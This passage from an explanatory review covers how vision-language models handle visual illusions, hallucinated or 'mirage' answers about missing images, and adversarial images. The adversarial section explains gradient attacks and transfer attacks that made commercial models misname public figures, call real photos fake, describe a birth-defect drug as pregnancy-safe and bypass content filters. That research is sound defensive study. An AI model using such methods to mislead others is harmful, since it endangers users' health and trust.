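For the figures about size, Sun and colleagues added an instruction telling the models to ignore what they knew and judge only by what was visible. GPT-5's accuracy on altered illusions rose from 1.98% to 65.95%, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 98.35% to 14.05%. Sun and colleagues describe this as an all-or-nothing switch between recall and visual analysis.

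The controls suggest that the errors could instead come from an illusion. Under the same instruction, GPT-5 still got every original control right, so it called equal shapes equal when nothing surrounded them. It misjudged equal shapes only when the inducers were present. But the questions asked only whether the sizes were the same, so we can't tell from the scores whether GPT-5 judged the shapes unequal in the direction that people do, and one of the three tests remains unresolved.

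### New drawings and eight forms of question

Eiji Watanabe, who led the PredNet study, designed an experiment that does record the direction. For *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions. Each illusion appeared in three conditions, and each condition had four drawings that varied in colour, size and layout. The normal condition showed the illusion, and the control left out the inducers. In the reversed condition, the inducers favoured the opposite answer or, for yes-or-no questions, produced another form of the same illusion.

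He showed every picture to two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and asked each model eight forms of question about it. The questions for the Müller-Lyer figure were as follows.

| Form | Content |
|---|---|
| False fact | States that the line people see as shorter is really the longer one, then asks which looks longer |
| Neutral | Asks which line looks longer |
| Warning | Warns against deceptive appearances, then asks which looks longer |
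| Physical fact | Asks which line is actually longer |
| Illusion | Mentions that the figure is an illusion, then asks which looks longer |
| Kind | Mentions that it is an illusion of length, then asks which looks longer |
| Name | Gives the name of the illusion, then asks which looks longer |
| Truth | States that the lines are equal, then asks which looks longer |

Each form had three wordings, and Watanabe asked each wording 16 times per picture. He ran both models with and without "thinking", where a model generates intermediate reasoning before it answers. That made 115,200 answers in each of four settings, or 460,800 in total. Every answer was a single word from a list of options.

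A simple count of illusion answers would be misleading. The question "Even so, which line looks longer?" invites the model to choose a side, and a model that always chose "top" would often match the illusion by luck. For the 13 illusions with two sides to choose from, Watanabe therefore set aside answers such as "same" and calculated a direction measure:

D = illusion-side answers / (illusion-side answers + other-side answers)

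Suppose a model answers "top" for 100 normal pictures and 100 reversed ones. "Top" is the illusion side in the first set and the opposite side in the second, so D is 100/200, or 0.5. If its answers follow the fins every time, D is 1. A value well below 0.5 means the answers consistently go against the illusion. D excludes "same" answers, so it can rest on very few cases. Watanabe therefore counted an effect only if at least 10% of answers named a side.

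The other 12 illusions had yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a triangle. For these he subtracted the share of illusion answers on the controls from the share on the illusion pictures, so a model that reports triangles equally often in both scores zero.

| Setting | Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | Illusion answers after hearing the truth | Average D after hearing the truth | Illusions where the drawing drove the answer |
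|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, no thinking | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, no thinking | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

Illusion answers almost vanished when the question was about the physical fact. They returned when it was about appearance, even after the model had been told the true answer. Among the questions about appearance, only the warning reduced illusion answers, and naming the illusion did not. The last column counts the illusions for which the statistics indicate that the drawing itself had an effect, beyond any fixed preference or recognition of the figure. The Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and checker-shadow figures were among those that met this test in every setting except Haiku without thinking.

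The results for Haiku with thinking turned off show why D is needed. It gave illusion answers 71% of the time after being told the truth, but its D was close to 0.5, so its choice of side hardly depended on the inducers.

The false fact gave a similar contrast. On control pictures, Sonnet usually agreed with the false statement, and only 16% of its answers that named a side contradicted it. On illusion pictures, it mostly contradicted the statement and chose the illusion side. Haiku without thinking tended to contradict the statement even on controls, apparently because it treated "even so" as a hint, so we can learn little from its answers to the illusion pictures.

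Some of the answers came from the figure's overall shape. Four illusions failed in this way in every setting:

- The Fraser spiral is a set of circles that people see as a spiral. The models still called it a spiral after Watanabe removed the twist that causes the effect.
- The Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern seem to move. The models reported movement or shimmering in controls that should look still.
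- The Kanizsa figure has notched discs that suggest a triangle with no drawn outline. The models reported a triangle in 90 to 100% of cases even when the notches faced outwards.

The fifth figure, for Haiku only, was the rotating snakes. Both models answered that the control rotated, but Sonnet with thinking gave the direction that the order of light and dark predicts, with a D of 0.99 on the neutral question, while Haiku gave the same direction regardless of the order. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' thinking included the illusion's name and its "typical" answer before the models gave their own.

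The models gave almost no illusion answers to the physical question, but this is weaker evidence of accurate vision than it seems. To check that the models could see small differences, Watanabe made one line or shape 10% larger, or one grey lighter, in some controls. On the neutral question, three of the four settings detected at least 99% of these differences, and Haiku without thinking detected 77%. But those controls had no inducers, and in the two-sided pictures that did, the correct answer was always "same". A model could therefore get the physical question right by recognising the figure and recalling that its lines are equal, which is how GPT-5 seems to have gone wrong in VI-Probe. Testing the Claude 5.5 models on figures with both inducers and a real difference would show whether they avoid that mistake.

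Watanabe collected no human answers and took the expected direction of each illusion from earlier research, so some of his drawings may affect people weakly or differently. He also tested only two models, both from one company, and they can't represent all vision-language models.

### Seeing the illusion or knowing about it

The evidence rules out the idea that Sonnet 5.5, at least, was simply repeating a memorised answer to a famous picture, because its answers changed to match when Watanabe reversed the inducers in new drawings. But the models also reported triangles and movement in the controls, which fits badly with the claim that they see as people do. The same model may use both recall and human-like perception, one for the Müller-Lyer figure and the other for the Kanizsa triangle.

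A third possibility is that a model has learned a general rule, such as that outward fins make a line look longer. It could find the fins in a new drawing and apply the rule. Its answers would be systematic, would switch when the fins were switched, and would change to "same" when the fins were removed. The model would therefore pass all three tests without misjudging any lengths.

The persistence of an illusion can't settle the matter either. When a person who has measured the lines still sees one as longer, knowledge has failed to correct perception. A model told that the lines are equal, however, can answer that one looks longer because people describe the figure that way. Watanabe accepts this limit and writes of the two explanations, "Our data cannot tell these apart."

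Thinking raised Haiku's D from near chance to almost 0.8, and it raised Sonnet's from 0.61 to 0.99 on the neutral question about the rotating snakes. People see the snakes turn without reasoning, so the improvement may come from applying a rule. But thinking may also help a model work out which shapes are in the picture, and Sonnet reached 0.94 on the snakes without thinking after being told the truth.

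Less famous figures make better tests, because a model is less likely to have learned what people say about them. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) used a figure in which people misjudge where a line would lead if it continued. None of the four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, could name the figure, yet they made the same error as people, and changing the prompt had no effect. The study found that the line's true direction was encoded accurately and that the error arose in late layers that process language.

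That result counts against the idea that the model was recalling a named illusion, but it isn't evidence that the model misread the image. The right information was present, as it was when Zou and Marttinen found that Qwen's internal representations encoded which object was nearer. If the error enters later, it differs from the illusions in the small image-restoring networks, where the output image contained the wrong greys. A model that fails to name a figure may still have learned something relevant to it. New illusions that researchers had tested on people but never published would make a cleaner test, and a generator like Sinapayen and Watanabe's could supply them.

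Someone who only needs a correct comparison can change the picture instead. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, for a competition that included both original and altered illusions. For one size comparison, they removed everything except the two orange circles, then flipped one over and laid it on the other, so that any difference in size showed as a ring. They also wrote a prompt for each type of figure and took a majority vote of five answers. On a sample of 63 images, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.75% without help and 98.41% with the full procedure.

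The procedure removes both the inducers and the familiar look of the figure, so its success fits either explanation. It also works only if the kind of illusion is specified in advance. On the full set of 630 images, the system answered correctly on 98.57% of the originals but only 82.38% of the altered figures.

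## Hallucination: reporting what the image does not contain

When a vision model reports a person in a picture of a coat on a hook, the error is an illusion. The model has misread the coat, and removing it would probably end the error. Reporting a person in a picture of an empty room is a hallucination, because the picture contains nothing to misread as a person.

A single expectation can make a model overlook something in an image or report something that isn't there. A model that expects dogs to have four legs may report four on a dog with five, overlooking one, or on a dog with three, adding one. Only the second error is a hallucination in the strict sense. Researchers often test for both errors together.

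### How likely words override the picture

Each word from a vision-language model depends on the text so far as well as on the image, so learned word patterns can lead the model to name something the image doesn't show. The model has learned from enormous amounts of text which words tend to go together. After "a desk with a keyboard and a", the word "mouse" is likely whatever the picture shows. Training pictures strengthen this tendency, because most desks with a keyboard also have a mouse. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Ye-Bin and colleagues (2024) removed commonly appearing objects from scenes. Models often answered that the missing object was still there.

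Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training doesn't remove this habit. Training penalises low probabilities for the correct answer, as measured by cross-entropy. The best model that ignores the image pays more, on average, than the best model that uses it. The difference is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

A is the answer, Q the question and V the image. H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, so I is the information the image adds once the question is known.

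That difference can be tiny. Suppose 99% of the training questions about a dog's legs have the answer "four" and 1% have the answer "three". A model that ignores the pictures and always assigns those probabilities to the two answers has an average penalty of 0.056, while a model that reads every picture perfectly has a penalty of zero. If the answers were evenly split, the average penalty for ignoring the pictures would be 0.69, about twelve times as large.

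Training data also rarely pair a question with a blank or unrelated picture, so the model gets little training in declining to answer. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that, when given such a picture, the model answers as if it had received the most likely picture for the question. This explanation is an assumption, unlike the penalty formula, which is a mathematical result.

### Asking about absent objects

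The simplest test is to ask a model whether a picture contains an object that isn't in it. POPE, a 2023 benchmark, established this kind of yes-or-no polling. A model that answers "yes" to everything gets every question about a present object right, so a score means little unless the test also asks about enough absent objects. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) left out yes-or-no questions because models tend to answer "yes".

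Newer tests are harder. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) gives models several pictures at once. The 29 models tested averaged 36.1%, and the best two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, scored 64.4% and 63.1%.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) compares ordinary pictures with versions altered to contradict expectation.

| Model | Object present? Original | Object present? Altered | Counting, original | Counting, altered |
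|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.1% | 57.7% | 93.2% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.8% | 62.3% | 84.1% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.6% | 31.9% | 88.3% | 14.8% |

When GPT-5 miscounted on the altered pictures, it nearly always gave the number expected of an ordinary object. But the alterations didn't always lower its score. On pictures from industry, it scored 85.1% on the altered versions and 72.6% on the originals.

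### Animals with an extra leg

Vo and colleagues tested whether models count what is in a picture or recall what is usually there. They had one AI model list 100 well-known animals and another draw each animal from the side, then add a leg. Discarding poor drawings left 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They showed each picture at three sizes to five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, and asked in two neutral wordings how many legs the animal had.

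The models answered correctly 2.12% of the time. Vo and colleagues also altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and built patterned grids with one odd cell. Across all seven tasks, the models averaged 17.05% accuracy and gave the expected but wrong answer 75.7% of the time. The same models made no mistakes on 66 unaltered pictures.

A probe on the models' vision encoders, the parts that turn a picture into visual tokens, counted legs with 95.26% accuracy, so a failure to encode the picture doesn't explain the errors well. Removing the background from the pictures raised the models' average accuracy to 38.14%, although the altered part stayed the same. The background apparently helps a model recognise the subject, which leads it to give the usual answer. GPT-5 made a similar mistake when it gave the textbook answer to altered illusion figures.

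Some of the tasks were hard for other reasons. Counting the rows of a game board, for example, is tedious even for someone with no expectations about it. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so a model's low score doesn't always mean it failed to see something obvious.

*CounterCount* deals with this problem by using mostly small numbers. Alzahrani and colleagues made 554 pairs of pictures that differ in one countable feature, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They gave 16 models four numbers to choose from, with reasoning turned off.

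| | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The human result for each picture is the majority vote of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes. The votes still show that the altered pictures were clear enough to count from.

The models chose the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%. The usual number therefore accounted for 77% of their errors, compared with about a third if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. The results hardly changed when the models had to supply a number themselves, so offering the usual number as an option didn't cause this bias.

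Removing a part misled the models more than adding one, since an extra part gives them something to detect. They gave the usual number for 64 to 67% of the pictures with something missing, compared with 22 to 36% of those with something extra. They therefore hallucinated in the strict sense, reporting a leg or ear that wasn't there, more often than they overlooked an extra one.

When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the picture itself triggers the expectation. Vo and colleagues found that writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points, so language can still strengthen that expectation.

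### Answers about a picture that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions, such as which fracture is visible in an X-ray, across 20 categories and sent them to models with no image attached. Another model, GPT-5, checked whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed any doubt. The researchers counted answers that did neither as *mirages*.

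The leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages over 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues distinguish a mirage, in which a model describes an image it never received, from a hallucination, which they define as an invented detail about an input that does exist. Under the broader definition, a mirage is the extreme case of hallucination, but in practice it differs in that the answer can be right. If a user forgets to attach a photograph of a dog and the model reports four legs, the answer may well match the photograph.

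The rate depends heavily on the prompt. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' own chat apps, but adding a line stating that the message had one attachment made them frequent again.

OpenAI's figures also vary. The company removed the images from CharXiv, a test about scientific charts, and measured how often its models answered anyway. At GPT-5's launch, it reported rates of 86.7% for o3 and 9% for GPT-5. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) then gave 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 88.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts with strict output rules, such as an instruction to reply only with an integer, which left no room to mention the missing chart. With looser rules, the rates were 34.1% and 54%, so the format explains only part of the rise. The launch test may have used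 different prompts, but the results for the two later models show that a new version can be worse.

AI models can answer many benchmark questions about images without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with the images removed, and the models kept on average 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which can be common on multiple-choice tests, but guessing doesn't fully explain the results. On MMMU-Pro, which the researchers ran with four options per question, GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% correctly without images and 76.0% with them, while guessing would give 25%.

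The researchers took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading vision-language models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. It had learned patterns in how people write such questions, so a high score on that benchmark is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

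Asadi and colleagues then discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images, which left about a quarter of them. On the remaining questions from a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's score with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, partly because of how the researchers selected the questions. Any of the three models would now score zero if it repeated its answers from the test without images. The new score is therefore a poor measure of GPT-5.1's skill at microscopy, but it shows that many of the model's earlier points were available without a microscope image.

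These findings don't show that models ignore pictures, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that they do. Ahmed and colleagues found that supplying the image improved accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across ten kinds of question. A single figure for a model's dependence on the image would be misleading because that dependence varies with the kind of question.

The missing-image test shows what a model can produce from the question alone, but not whether it would use a picture if it had one. The altered-animal test shows whether the model follows the picture or its expectation when the two disagree. When they agree, as with an ordinary dog, the model can answer "four" from either one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes the related point that an answer alone can't show whether the model based it on the picture.

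### Remedies and what they cost

One family of remedies compares answers with and without the visual evidence. Visual contrastive decoding does so while the model is writing. It scores each possible next word twice, once with the real picture and once with a distorted copy, and combines the results:

new score = (1 + α) × score with picture − α × score with distorted copy

The number α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose "mouse" scores 5 with either picture, while "notepad" scores 4 with the real one and 1 with the distorted one. The model would normally write "mouse". When α is 1, "mouse" stays at 5 and "notepad" rises to 7, because its score depended on the picture.

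A system can also compare whole answers in the same way. Asadi and colleagues report that a related system for heart images, which also tried rephrased questions, reduced mirages to zero without losing diagnostic accuracy. But a correct answer that is also the expected one may not change when the image is removed, so a system that rejected every unchanged answer would reject many correct ones.

Simpler measures have had modest effects on counting. Each row below gives average accuracy on altered pictures.

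| Remedy | Tested by | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the background | Vo and colleagues | 17.1% | 38.1% |
| Blur everything except the parts to count | Alzahrani and colleagues | 49.5% | 53.8% |
| Warn that pictures may be altered | Alzahrani and colleagues | 49.5% | 53.8% |

Blurring requires someone to mark the relevant parts first, so it doesn't help when the model is supposed to find them. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points. In Vo and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose with longer reasoning to about 40%, then fell as the reasoning got even longer.

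Ahmed and colleagues changed the training instead. They first trained the link between a model's vision and language parts to match questions with the right pictures. They then showed the model each question with its proper picture, a blank one, a wrong picture of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray), and a wrong picture of a different kind. The model had to answer when given the proper picture and decline in the other three cases. Across ten models whose weights anyone can download, the rate of answers without valid evidence fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. An automated judge produced these figures, and a check against human labels suggests that it overcounted such answers both before and after the training.

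For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, the method cut the rate of mirages on blank pictures from 73.9% to 0.4%. On wrong pictures of the same kind, the rate fell only from 37.5% to 24.4%. Refusals of questions that the model should have answered rose from 2.6% to 14.8% on average, and reached 25.0% in one run.

A smaller experiment supports the theory about training. Further training on proper pictures alone raised Qwen's rate of unsupported answers from 44.7% to 96.4%. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about proper pictures left the rate at 77.3%, so the improvement depended on the blank and wrong pictures. But the full method brought no clear improvement on HallusionBench, a separate test of whether answers depend on the image, so a model can learn to notice a missing picture and still invent things about a picture it is given.

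### When expectation should win

Relying on expectation isn't always a fault. Yang and colleagues point out that people use context and prior knowledge to cope with noise, ambiguity and hidden objects. A driver who sees the front half of a car behind a van is right to assume the car has a back half. On this view, the models in these experiments are doing what any good perceiver does, but the researchers have chosen pictures for which expectation gives the wrong answer.

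Bayes' rule shows how much weight an expectation deserves. It can be written with odds:

odds after seeing the picture = odds before × how much better the picture fits

Suppose one dog in 1,000 has three legs and the rest have four. A blurred photograph that fits three legs ten times better than four raises the probability of three to only about 1%, so "four" is still the sensible answer. A sharp photograph that fits three legs 100,000 times better raises it to 99%. Prior expectation should therefore influence the answer less as the image gets clearer.

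Human scores confirm that the pictures in *CounterCount* were clear, but the models still chose the usual number for 39.1% of them, so they gave too much weight to expectation. This may do little harm on average in daily use, because oddities such as five-legged dogs are rare. But people often use vision systems to find rare cases, such as a machine with a missing bolt or a scan with an unusual growth.

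Without an image, a model can answer only from expectation. "Four" is a good guess for the number of legs on a dog, but millions of licence plates are possible, so a specific answer such as BYR 3342 is almost certainly wrong, and expectation can't justify it. Even a good guess misleads the user if the model presents it as something it saw.

The objection has more force against the remedies. As Ahmed and colleagues increased the blur on proper pictures, the refusal rate of a version of Qwen trained only to decline rose from 22.2% to 74.8%. Some of those refusals were presumably right, because heavy blur can destroy the detail that a question asks about. In other cases, the model may have lost the ability that the objection defends, which is to make a reasonable judgement from a poor view.

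## Adversarial examples: small changes that alter what a model sees

An *adversarial example* is a picture that someone has altered in precisely the ways that mislead a model. The change can be much fainter than blur and still cause more errors, because blur removes detail from the whole picture, whether or not the model needs it.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give the standard definition. A picture x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and y is its correct label. An altered picture x′ is an adversarial example if it meets two conditions:

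the model's highest-scoring class for x′ is not y

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for the size of the change, and ε is its limit. The most common measure of size is the largest change to any single number. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker also chooses the wrong answer, such as "gibbon" for a panda.

An image in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. For CIFAR-10, the usual limit on how much an attacker may change each value is 8/255 of that range, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all 3,072 values at once. For ImageNet's larger photographs, the usual limit is 4/255.

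The limit is meant to keep the correct label the same. Without it, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and "dog" would be the right answer. But the limit only roughly matches human judgement of how much a picture has changed. Moving a picture one pixel to the side changes the values along sharp edges by far more than 8 steps, although hardly anyone would notice. A model that withstands every change within the limit may still fail on a shifted picture.

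*Robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly under every change within the limit. With up to 17 possible settings for each of 3,072 values, one picture has as many as 17^3,072 altered versions, a number with 3,780 digits. Nobody can try them all, so researchers usually run strong attacks and count the pictures that the model still classifies correctly. If the result is wrong, it is too high, because a better attack may find errors that the earlier ones missed.

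The result also depends on what the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and any defence. Liu and colleagues call this the most stringent test. A *black-box* attacker can only send the model pictures and read its answers.

### Many tiny changes in the same direction

A simple linear classifier shows how faint changes can add up. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. To lower the total, an attacker reduces every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. If the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01 and each input moves by the full 8/255, the total falls by

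3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If a picture's total were 0.9, it would drop to about −0.06, and the answer would switch from "cat" to "dog". Each input contributes only about 0.0003 to this drop on average, and no single value changes visibly.

Random noise of the same strength has far less effect because its effects on the total mostly cancel out. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and each input moves up or down at random, the total typically changes by about 0.017. The attacker's change moves the total 55 times as much because every input moves in the harmful direction.

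A neural network is not linear, but over a small enough range it behaves almost as if it were. The *gradient* then plays the part of the weights. It gives, for each input, how fast the loss rises as that input increases. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, takes a single step:

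x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The gradient's sign is +1 or −1, so each input value moves by the full limit in whichever direction raises the loss. This does not establish whether the model's near-linearity explains why adversarial examples exist.

One large step can miss, because the gradient may point elsewhere by the time the picture has moved. *Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

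xₜ = x + clip(xₜ₋₁ − x + α × sign(gradient at xₜ₋₁), −ε, ε)

Here α is the step size, and "clip" resets any value past the limit to the limit. With steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, a red value of 120 might rise to 122, 124, 126 and 128. It then stays at 128 if the gradient still points upwards, or falls if the gradient has reversed.

Liu and colleagues point out that raising a model's loss does not always change its answer. In their example, one altered picture cut the probability of the correct class to 30.25%, but the answer stayed right because the strongest wrong class had only 20.24%. Another version left the correct class at 34.74% but changed the answer by raising one wrong class to 57.45%. PGD would select the first version because its loss is higher, so a model can withstand PGD even when a different alteration would fool it. Liu and colleagues' own attack first lowers the probability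 of the correct class and then raises that of the strongest wrong one, and they report that it beats earlier attacks.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

These methods need the model's weights, which companies usually keep secret for their leading models. An attacker can instead alter a picture to fool a public model and then show it to the one with secret weights. If the second model makes the mistake too, the attack *transfers*.

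The two models don't have to be very similar. Suppose a second linear classifier also has weights of 0.01 and −0.01, but their signs match the first classifier's for only 60% of the inputs. Then 60% of the attacker's changes help and 40% hurt, so the total still falls by a fifth of 0.96, or about 0.19. That is 11 times the typical effect of random noise. Models that learn from similar pictures tend to rely on similar patterns, so some agreement between them is likely.

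Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, suggest that attacks transfer between models because they add features of the target concept, rather than exploiting the quirks of one network. They used public CLIP models, which learn to represent a picture and its caption by similar lists of numbers. They altered an image of random noise until these models matched it to a phrase about a celebrity smoking. A figure with a cigarette became visible in the noise, along with fragments of the words. When they gave the picture to Grok, a model from another company, it generated a realistic image of the same celebrity smoking.

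This is evidence that the models share some features. But because the picture began as noise, it can't show how much of the target's appearance is in a faint change to an ordinary photograph.

### Attacks on vision-language models

In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used PGD to attack two models with public weights, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, and asked them questions about the altered images. Both became less accurate. Llama started with lower accuracy but lost less of it, especially under larger changes. Fox and colleagues conclude that accuracy on unaltered images does not necessarily predict robustness, although a model that starts with lower accuracy also has less accuracy to lose.

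Zhang and colleagues tested commercial models, mostly without access to their weights. They altered photographs so that public CLIP models mistook them for something else, then asked models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 about the altered images. They chose a basic, long-known method to show how little skill an attacker needs.

One experiment altered photographs of ten public figures so that each would resemble, to the CLIP models, each of the other nine in turn. No pixel value could change by more than 8/255 of its full range.

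| Model | Named the person the attacker chose | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were left out because they refuse to identify people in photographs. Preventing a model from recognizing someone was much easier than making it give a chosen name. Models almost never gave the chosen name when the image change was limited to 4/255, so an attack that transfers between models needs a larger change than the smallest that can fool a known classifier.

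An attack with a low success rate can still be effective, since attackers can test pictures privately before publishing one. If each attempt independently had a 22% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one success.

Another experiment altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events to match the phrase "fake news". When models were asked whether the events were real, the share of answers calling them fake ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for an image-generating version of Gemini 3 Pro. These answers are harder to interpret because the photographs really had been altered, and in a separate check the models could pick out an altered picture by its visible noise. Some of the "fake" answers may have been responses to the tampering rather than to the phrase. Testing noise of the same strength aimed at an unrelated phrase would help to separate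 the two.

That explanation can't account for the errors about medicine. Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects to resemble a supplement for pregnant women. Five of the six models tested described the pictured product as safe to take during pregnancy in all five attempts. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the drug. In a shopping test, the researchers altered a picture of a $50 watch to resemble a Rolex, and every model recommended it over a $440 watch that all of them had recommended before the change. The method also got pictures past some content filters.

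The models in these experiments misread a picture and then answer honestly based on that misreading. Training a model to refuse harmful requests or tell the truth doesn't address this, because the error occurs before the model forms its answer. A second tool may not correct the error either. When Zhang and colleagues gave Google's reverse image search an altered photograph of one public figure, it returned results about another.

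The attacks have practical limitations. Vision-language models read text well, so pictures with prominent writing are harder to disguise. The drug package needed a limit of 32/255, four times the limit used for the photographs of public figures. A long answer can also expose the attack, as when a model explains its advice by naming a product that is not in the picture. Even at 8/255, a careful viewer can sometimes see a pattern in the altered image, although a person scrolling past may miss it.

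### Training on altered pictures

The most direct defence is to train a model on adversarial examples. *Adversarial training* looks for the weights θ that make the loss as low as possible when an attacker makes it as high as possible:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the picture, L is the loss, and the average is over the training pictures. The inner part is the attack, in which a method such as PGD searches for the most harmful change to each picture within the limit. The outer part then adjusts the weights to improve the model's performance on the altered pictures, and the cycle repeats with new attacks on the updated model.

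Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. If each attack takes ten steps, every weight update requires eleven gradient calculations instead of one. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) explains that this makes the method hard to use at scale.

Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public ranking of classifiers that resist attacks, lists two networks with the same ResNet-50 design for ImageNet. The one with ordinary training classifies 76.52% of pictures correctly when they are unaltered and 0% under attack at 4/255. The adversarially trained one classifies 64.02% correctly when they are unaltered and 34.96% under the same attack.

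According to Communications of the ACM, robustness often rises at first in adversarial training and then falls partway through, a problem called robust overfitting. The standard method uses a single loss, which the attack raises and the training lowers. Alex Robey, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues avoided the problem by giving the attack and the training different objectives. Robustness kept improving, although the final model resisted attacks about as well as one trained in the usual way. Robey expects adversarial training to be harder for generative models because they are larger and more complex.

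### A guarantee from random noise

Adversarial training does not prove that a model will withstand a stronger attack, but *randomized smoothing* provides a limited guarantee. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change smaller than a certain radius R can alter the winning answer:

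R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the winner's share of the votes and p_B is the runner-up's. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. R measures the length of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual values.

Suppose σ is 0.25, the winner gets 90% of the votes and a single runner-up gets the other 10%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

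R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32

The guarantee works because two slightly different pictures produce heavily overlapping sets of noisy copies, so a small change can shift only a limited share of the votes. In this example, the worst possible change of length 0.32 would reduce the winner's share from 90% to 50%, and any smaller change would leave it in the lead.

The radius is small compared with the changes made by the usual attacks. A change of length 0.32, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, moves each value by about 1.5 steps out of 255. Moving every value by 8 steps gives a length of 1.74. Guaranteeing the answer against all changes of that length with the same noise would require the classifier to misread no more than about one noisy copy in 500 billion. Stronger noise increases the radius for a given share of votes, but it also hides more of the picture, which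 makes a high share harder to achieve.

In practice, the system has to estimate the vote shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. Classifying thousands of noisy copies also takes a lot of computation. The guarantee covers only the stability of the answer, so a system that calls a cat a dog in 90% of the copies gets the same certified radius as one that correctly calls it a cat in 90% of them.

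Other methods can prove robustness at the usual limit of 8/255, but with much lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at that limit. It classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 94.78% for an ordinary network.

### Defences that only hide the way in

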